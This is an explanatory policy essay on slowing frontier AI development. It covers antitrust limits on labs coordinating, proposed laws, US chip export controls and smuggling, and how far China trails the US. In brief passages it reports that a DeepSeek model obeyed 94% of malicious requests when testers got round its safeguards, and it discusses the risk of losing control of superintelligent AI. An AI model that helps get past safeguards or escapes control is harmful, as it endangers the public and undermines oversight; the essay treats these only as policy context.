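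The case looks hard to win on those facts, because the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and general support for pacing is not obviously a promise to limit output. Altman's one definite commitment that day was to admit evaluators. Felstead also notes that courts have not treated tacit coordination between rivals as an illegal agreement under Section 1. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and makes executives more careful about what they say to one another.

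Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between labs, or at least grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They may both be right, since some safety work carries much less legal risk than an agreement on the pace of development.

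### What officials have offered

Officials quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq have welcomed cooperation on safety but not an antitrust exemption for it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Their predecessors, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products. That is true of many products, but a company that takes more care over safety can lose to a competitor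 that takes less.

Woodward alluded to a possible model, a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. A similar statement on AI could cover incidents, weaknesses in models and defences. The 2014 statement does not extend to sensitive matters such as output and strategic plans, and the pace of AI development is much closer to those than to technical information about threats. A similar statement would make it safer for a lab to warn its rivals about a dangerous capability, but the lab could not count on protection if they all agreed to stop training.

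Felstead also proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines. Another of Felstead's proposals is for labs to ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Both measures would be fairly quick, but neither would stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing.

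Congress could provide firmer protection. One option is to extend a 2015 law that exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust rules. Another is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions when they clearly reduce a specific risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Of these proposals, this amendment would most help labs agree to pause, although labs could still refuse to join.

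### What a law could do

A law requiring labs to slow down would also bind the unwilling ones. It would largely remove the antitrust problem too, because the labs would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Anthropic voluntarily keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, but Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer a lab might be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too, as would be expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

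Experience in other industries supports the case for legal backing. Askell and colleagues compare two self-regulation programmes, Responsible Care in the American chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which profit from being first, do not keep lowering safety standards to beat their rivals. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

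The law Amodei has outlined would require labs to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. Public agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. The law would also include resident evaluators, limits on the overall pace of frontier development, and the waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his more limited proposals from June, which included mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

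Le Pogam objects that this would make the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not the officials who could shut it down. thezvi supports regulation but doubts that labs would follow its spirit. He thinks a determined company could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. For example, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, while keeping a separate policy for its own use. A waiting period would be harder to evade on paper, but inspectors would still need to know when a lab had finished training a model and what it was using the model for.

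By early December 2026, Amodei's principles were still an outline for a bill. The ban on superintelligence that Casar and Sanders propose goes much further than he wants. The three bills he supports by name concern chips and would not limit the pace of American labs. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. An attempt in 2025 would have blocked state regulation without replacing it with federal rules.

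The president would probably struggle to limit the speed of AI development without Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute explicitly covers frontier training runs or limits on capability. An administration would have to rely on emergency or wartime powers that no president has used to slow a technology. The Supreme Court recently interpreted one of those powers narrowly in a case about tariffs.

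A new American law would also have limits. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI companies could relocate easily, so if one country set strict rules, others might offer looser ones to attract them. Moving is probably harder now that frontier labs depend on enormous data centres. But an American law slowing AI development would not apply to Chinese labs.

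## Why restrict rivals' access to frontier AI, and do the restrictions work?

The US government can still hold Chinese labs back by stopping American companies from selling them the best chips, as it has done since 2022. Some American labs now also refuse to let Chinese-owned companies use their models. The chip restrictions have left Chinese developers short of compute, but developers can partly get around them. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China gets about 24% of its AI computing power by renting chips in other countries and about 22% from smuggled chips.

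### Military advantage, political values and time for safety

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones in some respects and cost less to train, which seemed to suggest that export controls were not working. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that the controls had become even more important. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

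Anthropic has since given an example of the military danger. Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

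A second aim is for democratic rather than authoritarian values to shape AI. Chhabra told the senators that the contest was fundamentally about this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two scenarios for that year, explains one way it could matter. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do that work instead.

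The third aim is to gain time for safety measures. The paper warns that a close race would discourage testing and regulation, and suggests that closing the loopholes in current restrictions could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

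Advocates usually present these aims together, but the aims can require different policies. For military advantage, a bigger lead is always better, and Chhabra asks for as large a lead as possible. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, which shrinks the lead. The conflict is clearest over recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Amodei suggested that recursive self-improvement might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one, but his 2026 pacing plan would slow that process.

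An American lead in AI would do more to influence international rules than to prevent repression inside China. The Chinese authorities already use facial recognition and biometric data against minorities in Xinjiang, and models a year or two behind the frontier may be good enough to automate much more of this repression.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening its Chinese competitors, although it gave up revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has argued for looser rules and would earn more under them.

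### What a country can withhold

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions prevent China from buying them legally. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled less advanced equipment and still get some tools, parts and servicing from American allies with looser rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei therefore wants democracies to share chips and tools freely with one another while jointly denying them to adversaries. Chhabra thinks controlling the tools will give leverage for longer than controlling chips, because the tools are much harder to smuggle or copy. Breaches should also be easier to trace, since few companies make the machines and buyers depend on those companies for maintenance.

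Finished chips are easier to move. American companies design the best ones, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may buy them. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening an office elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Smugglers get around the requirement by sending chips through intermediaries in other countries. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers and other technology to China.

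Investigators find smuggled chips in several ways:

- They inspect warehouses and data centres. According to one indictment, an American officer who visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 saw dummy servers carrying stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.
- They compare purchases with stock. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The United States blacklisted the company in November 2026.
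- They compare customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Software could also help enforce the restrictions. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia offers customers a tool it built that can indicate which country a chip is in, but opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

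A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. For years the bureau advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, so data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries could rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier or data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if the chips will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the same generation in early 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

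Enforcing this rule depends on knowing who is using the chips and why. The rule covers access through intermediaries, so data centres are expected to check who owns their customers. It exempts recommendation systems run by shops and social networks, but Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also develop advanced models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also required when someone else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

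Labs control access to their own models. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using Claude, because Chinese firms had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Chhabra said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier lab had gone so far. Customers can still lie about who they are. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for distillation, and in April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft from American labs, according to The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026).

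Distillation has legitimate uses. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells customers tools for it. The dispute is about large-scale copying without permission. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that this is illegal, which suggests that the current law is uncertain. It also wants American labs to share information about suspicious accounts. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they are victims, although Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut for Chinese labs. None of this evidence shows how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation.

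A lab can withhold its model weights completely by keeping them on its own servers, but it may not notice a theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced worldwide export controls on the weights of certain advanced models (Hogan Lovells, 2025) as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Amodei wants the law to require strong security for weights, including regular attempts to break in to test it.

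Research know-how is probably the hardest thing to withhold, because people take it with them when they change jobs and nobody can count it at a border. A ban on sharing research would also hurt American labs, because they can learn from their rivals. Amodei praised DeepSeek's innovations in engineering efficiency and expected American labs to adopt them.

### Repeated changes in American policy

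The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the first broad US controls, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times since.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
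| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
| April 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, a less powerful chip made to comply with the rules |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
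| November 2026 | It restricts remote access and requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

Under the H200 policy, the bureau reviews each application instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, which imposes a 25% tariff on them before they go to China. A seller can ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers. The Federal Register rule also makes the buyer responsible for preventing unauthorised remote use of the chips.

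At first, China received far fewer chips than the government had approved. Reuters reports that the government licensed nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

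Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The number of waiting chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what H100s cost in some known smuggling cases. Even if far fewer than 600,000 were in Hong Kong, by late 2026 the Chinese government was holding back chips that Washington had approved for sale.

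The new rule on remote access may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The bureau's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

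### How short of compute is China?

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, and makes two estimates for the period up to the end of 2025. The first starts with the chips in alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reaches 530,000 after adjusting for false allegations and assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gives 700,000. The combined central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

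The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. These figures are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own estimates as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because little is known about smuggling and remote access.

Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $11 billion. Amodei was partly right, because journalists and prosecutors have uncovered a good deal of the trade. But they often did so after the chips had gone, and Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept.

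China cannot yet replace the missing chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited by David Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2% of American production.

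Chinese leaders and developers have also acknowledged a shortage. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told senior officials to "face up to the gap" in key AI technologies. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These statements are useful evidence because they come from the people the controls affect. But Anthropic selected them to support its case, and executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to stress their need.

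The main evidence against the controls is that Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Amodei attributed DeepSeek's success to its large stock of chips. Some were types that Nvidia could legally sell at the time, and others had probably been smuggled. Anthropic similarly attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes and distillation. These explanations may be correct, but they make the case for controls hard to disprove, because supporters can say that the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind and that they need to be stricter if the labs keep up.

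The November rule could provide a better test, because it threatens nearly a quarter of China's computing power within 90 days. If Chinese labs lost that capacity and still kept pace a year later, it would be harder to argue that access to chips largely determines their progress. In an early sign that the rule matters, a data-centre company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia one day after the rule took effect. The rule could still have only a small effect on Chinese compute. Some data centres that lose Chinese customers may smuggle their chips into China, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong could replace much of the lost capacity if Beijing let them in.

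### Objections to the restrictions

Critics argue that controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China was making an aggressive effort to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes have not closed the gap. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips support this reply, because they show that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers even when American chips are available. But the controls probably still help Huawei, because they give private companies that might have preferred Nvidia a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. American Action Forum's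 *Beyond Chips* concludes from the Cold War that export controls can slow a rival's technological progress but not stop it.

American companies also lose sales. China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. Kessler defended H200 exports by arguing that they would strengthen the American technology industry, and critics of the controls warn that lost customers may not return. Chhabra thinks the sales would do more harm later. In his view, this happened with 5G mobile networks, where Western technology filled gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese firms could compete worldwide. Other customers may also make up for some of the lost demand. Data centres in Southeast Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

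China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Chhabra says Beijing wants a deal in which the United States supplies advanced technology while Chinese officials decide how much of these metals to sell in return. He argues that such a deal would last only until China could make the technology itself. That is a reason not to rely on the deal for long, but a shortage would still do damage until the United States and its allies developed other supplies.

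Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the objection that is hardest to answer with tighter chip controls. Using them takes less compute, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect data to improve industrial AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if controls on training compute succeed. Chan likewise says that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption than about building the most powerful model. Anthropic answers that businesses use Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones, and that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models private. Serving models to millions of users also takes a lot of chips. But a factory with a good enough model can keep using it even if Washington restricts the next generation of chips.

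## How much would a country lose by slowing down alone?

Chinese labs learn a great deal from American ones, so an American slowdown might slow China too. If it did, the United States would lose less by going first, and S, its payoff for slowing down alone, would be higher. In the example with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, S might rise from 0 to 1.5 if a country that slowed down alone would still be ahead. Slowing down would then be its better choice even against a rival that raced. If slowing down alone meant permanent domination by the rival, slowing down would make sense only under an agreement that let the country check the rival's compliance.

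Fear of that second outcome is common in the American debate. According to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge. The fear is also useful to companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. David Sacks says "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales as White House AI czar.

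### How far behind is China?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Other estimates are similar. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Amodei says it seldom exceeds six to twelve months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

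These figures differ partly because researchers define catching up differently. Most leading Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, from Epoch AI, finds that the best open models have been four months behind since January 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the gap would be six months. A third method divides the average gap of 8 points on an index by the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates the frontier gains, which gives nearly seven months.

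The gap also depends on which skill is measured. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A new kind of model can also reset the measured gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model did this in September 2024 by making the older tests too easy.

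Percentages are harder to interpret than months. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces this figure to Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so this difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking a network or doing research. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

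Comparing release dates can understate the lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos from February to June 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that China will have an equivalent in February 2027, which would be eight months after Mythos's release but a year after Anthropic first held it back.

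Except for that forecast, these measures all estimate how long ago the frontier was where China is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to reach today's frontier. A government considering a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking gap, which depends on how much Chinese labs could achieve without new American work to follow.

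### How a leader pulls its follower along

The benefit of following closely, which ChinaTalk calls drafting, comes partly from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now use more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a task by trial and error. Distillation lets a follower skip much of that computation. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

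Waiting also saves money on data, because suppliers often sell the newest datasets and practice tasks for far less a few months later. A breakthrough at one lab also shows others what is possible and gives them the confidence to attempt it, an effect that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares to the four-minute mile. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

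Some Chinese labs deliberately wait for others to train base models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people at these labs said it can make more sense to build on someone else's base model than to train one. But they had DeepSeek's model in mind, and Chinese labs could go on learning from one another if American progress slowed.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on American labs' work. The second figure comes largely from the Institute for Progress, which calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation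 cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

The agreement between these figures is weaker confirmation than it seems because, according to Heffernan, the institute's analysis also uses Epoch AI's index, so the expected and observed leads are not independent. And if distillation accounts for the whole difference between them, then cheaper data, leaked methods and the Chinese labs' own ingenuity contributed nothing. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, but it may be worth less if good engineering explains part of the difference.

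Several writers think Chinese progress owes more to engineering than to distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for one Chinese lab's success is that the lab is very good at its work. By contrast, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. In *America First*, mtslive argues that labs dependent on American models would not simply take over if those models improved more slowly, but admits that the evidence of dependence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". Khan's estimate is therefore only a reasonable guess.

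### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and then delays for six. How much of its lead it loses depends on whether the delay also slows China, and by how much, and on whether American labs slow development or only release their models later.

| Progress China loses | American lead if labs really slow down | American lead if labs only delay release |
|---|---|---|
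| None | 1 month | 7 months |
| Half (3 months) | 4 months | 10 months |
| All (6 months) | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column counts unreleased models. Someone comparing only public releases would see the smaller leads in the middle column and might think China was about to catch up while the true American lead was growing.

ChinaTalk's figures support the middle row. China would be about 14 months behind without drafting, and drafting halves that to seven. If American labs slowed by six months while China's own research continued, the gap without drafting would shrink to eight months, and drafting would halve that to four. The top row would be right if drafting hardly mattered. The bottom row would require China to depend completely on the United States, like the water-skier in the Hindustan Times article, who can never overtake the boat.

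A short American slowdown could shrink the lead by more than the figure in the middle row. Chinese labs seven months behind would still have seven months of released models to learn from, so the slowdown might not hold them back much until they had absorbed those models.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to limit what labs can use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement in AI takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. American labs could give up half their compute and still be nearly ten months ahead without drafting, or about five months with it. This calculation relies on past progress, when people did most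 of the research, so it is a weak guide to how much a limit on automated research would shorten the lead.

The other way to slow down is to hold finished models back for longer testing. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. Labs would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. Because development would continue, delaying release would do more to prevent misuse by customers than to prevent a lab from losing control of its own models.

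Chip restrictions could offset some of the lead lost by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a third of the compute it can use for its most advanced models, and that the November rule could cut off much of this if the government enforces it. The six months in the title are a lead in compute, but by the same 16-to-13 rule, losing a third of its compute would set China back only about two months in capability.

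Many safety rules would delay AI development by far less than six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists demands such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and describes them as relatively cheap. China has already accepted a longer delay than such rules would cause. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Yet by January 2025, DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a follower can make up lost time by copying the leader.

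### The case against going first

The most serious objection is that a month will not always bring the same amount of progress. If AI made research three times as fast, a country that reached that point seven months before its rival could make 21 months of progress at today's pace before the rival got there. A country that slowed down too much beforehand could give its rival this advantage. CNAS warned in June 2026 that such a threshold was approaching and noted that the Chinese company MiniMax already claimed that one of its models had helped to train itself.

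The average lead may also overstate the lead in agentic coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. ChinaTalk finds that this is where China is closest to the United States. Hiding a model's reasoning does not fully protect this skill from copying, because customers can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes. Slowing down therefore carries the greatest competitive risk at the stage when Amodei and other supporters of pacing most want to slow down.

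A slowdown might also encourage Chinese labs to innovate. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He may have done this out of fear of the White House, but AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he also thought copying would make it hard to overtake the United States. If American labs released less that was worth copying, other Chinese companies might reach the same conclusion. They already lead the world in research on making models more efficient. But original research requires many experiments, which need chips. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster. China is therefore unlikely to overtake the United States through innovation during a delay of a few months, but it could over several years.

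Some Americans fear that China has other advantages that tests of its models do not show. Qian examines several and finds that they would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

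Secret models make the American lead hard to measure. American labs may be further ahead than their releases suggest, but a Chinese company or government project could also have a model that outsiders don't know about. When the lead is about seven months, an error of two or three months could determine whether a slowdown is safe.

### When one lab slows down

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times in September that no AI company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception, and a longer one would be much riskier. A lab with a three-month lead that delayed for six months would end up three months behind if its rivals kept their pace. Its American rivals would probably lose less from the delay than Chinese labs would, because the American labs have the compute to make their own discoveries.

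A lab that falls behind can adopt the leaders' methods, which spread quickly between labs in the same city. If Chinese labs can stay within about seven months of the frontier with a sixteenth of the compute, a well-equipped American lab should be able to stay closer. Its technical loss would be limited, though it could still lose customers and investors. The United States would have some of the same protection if China took the lead, provided that Chinese labs kept publishing their models and that self-improving AI had not already put those labs too far ahead to catch.

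If one American lab slows down, the country loses very little, because other American labs maintain the national lead. A law that slowed every American lab equally would reduce that lead but leave the labs' ranking much the same. So a single lab that says it cannot slow down because of China usually has more to fear from its closest American rival.

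## Do restrictions on a rival help or hinder an agreement with it?

Chip restrictions may let the United States slow its AI development alone for a few months without losing its lead, but a longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Restrictions are most likely to help secure that agreement if the United States is willing to lift some of them in exchange for Chinese restraint. If it keeps them in place whatever China does, China has less to gain by signing, and the United States may have more to gain by breaking the agreement.

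### How restrictions could help

Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. In the third step of his September plan, he asked democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. On this view the two policies support each other, because the controls preserve a lead that gives American labs time for safety work during the talks. The talks might not have to succeed, since ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own labs without a deal.

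Anthropic says the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the American advantage is large. In its favourable scenario for 2028, that advantage gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Noah Smith offers a reason in *America is still beating China in the AI race*, on his blog Noahpinion. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party seeks power and is therefore much more likely to accept limits if the United States is comfortably ahead.

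A weaker rival also makes it safer to hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. The paper uses this example to explain why a state might race despite the danger, but the example also supports export controls, because the same government would hold back if controls cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%.

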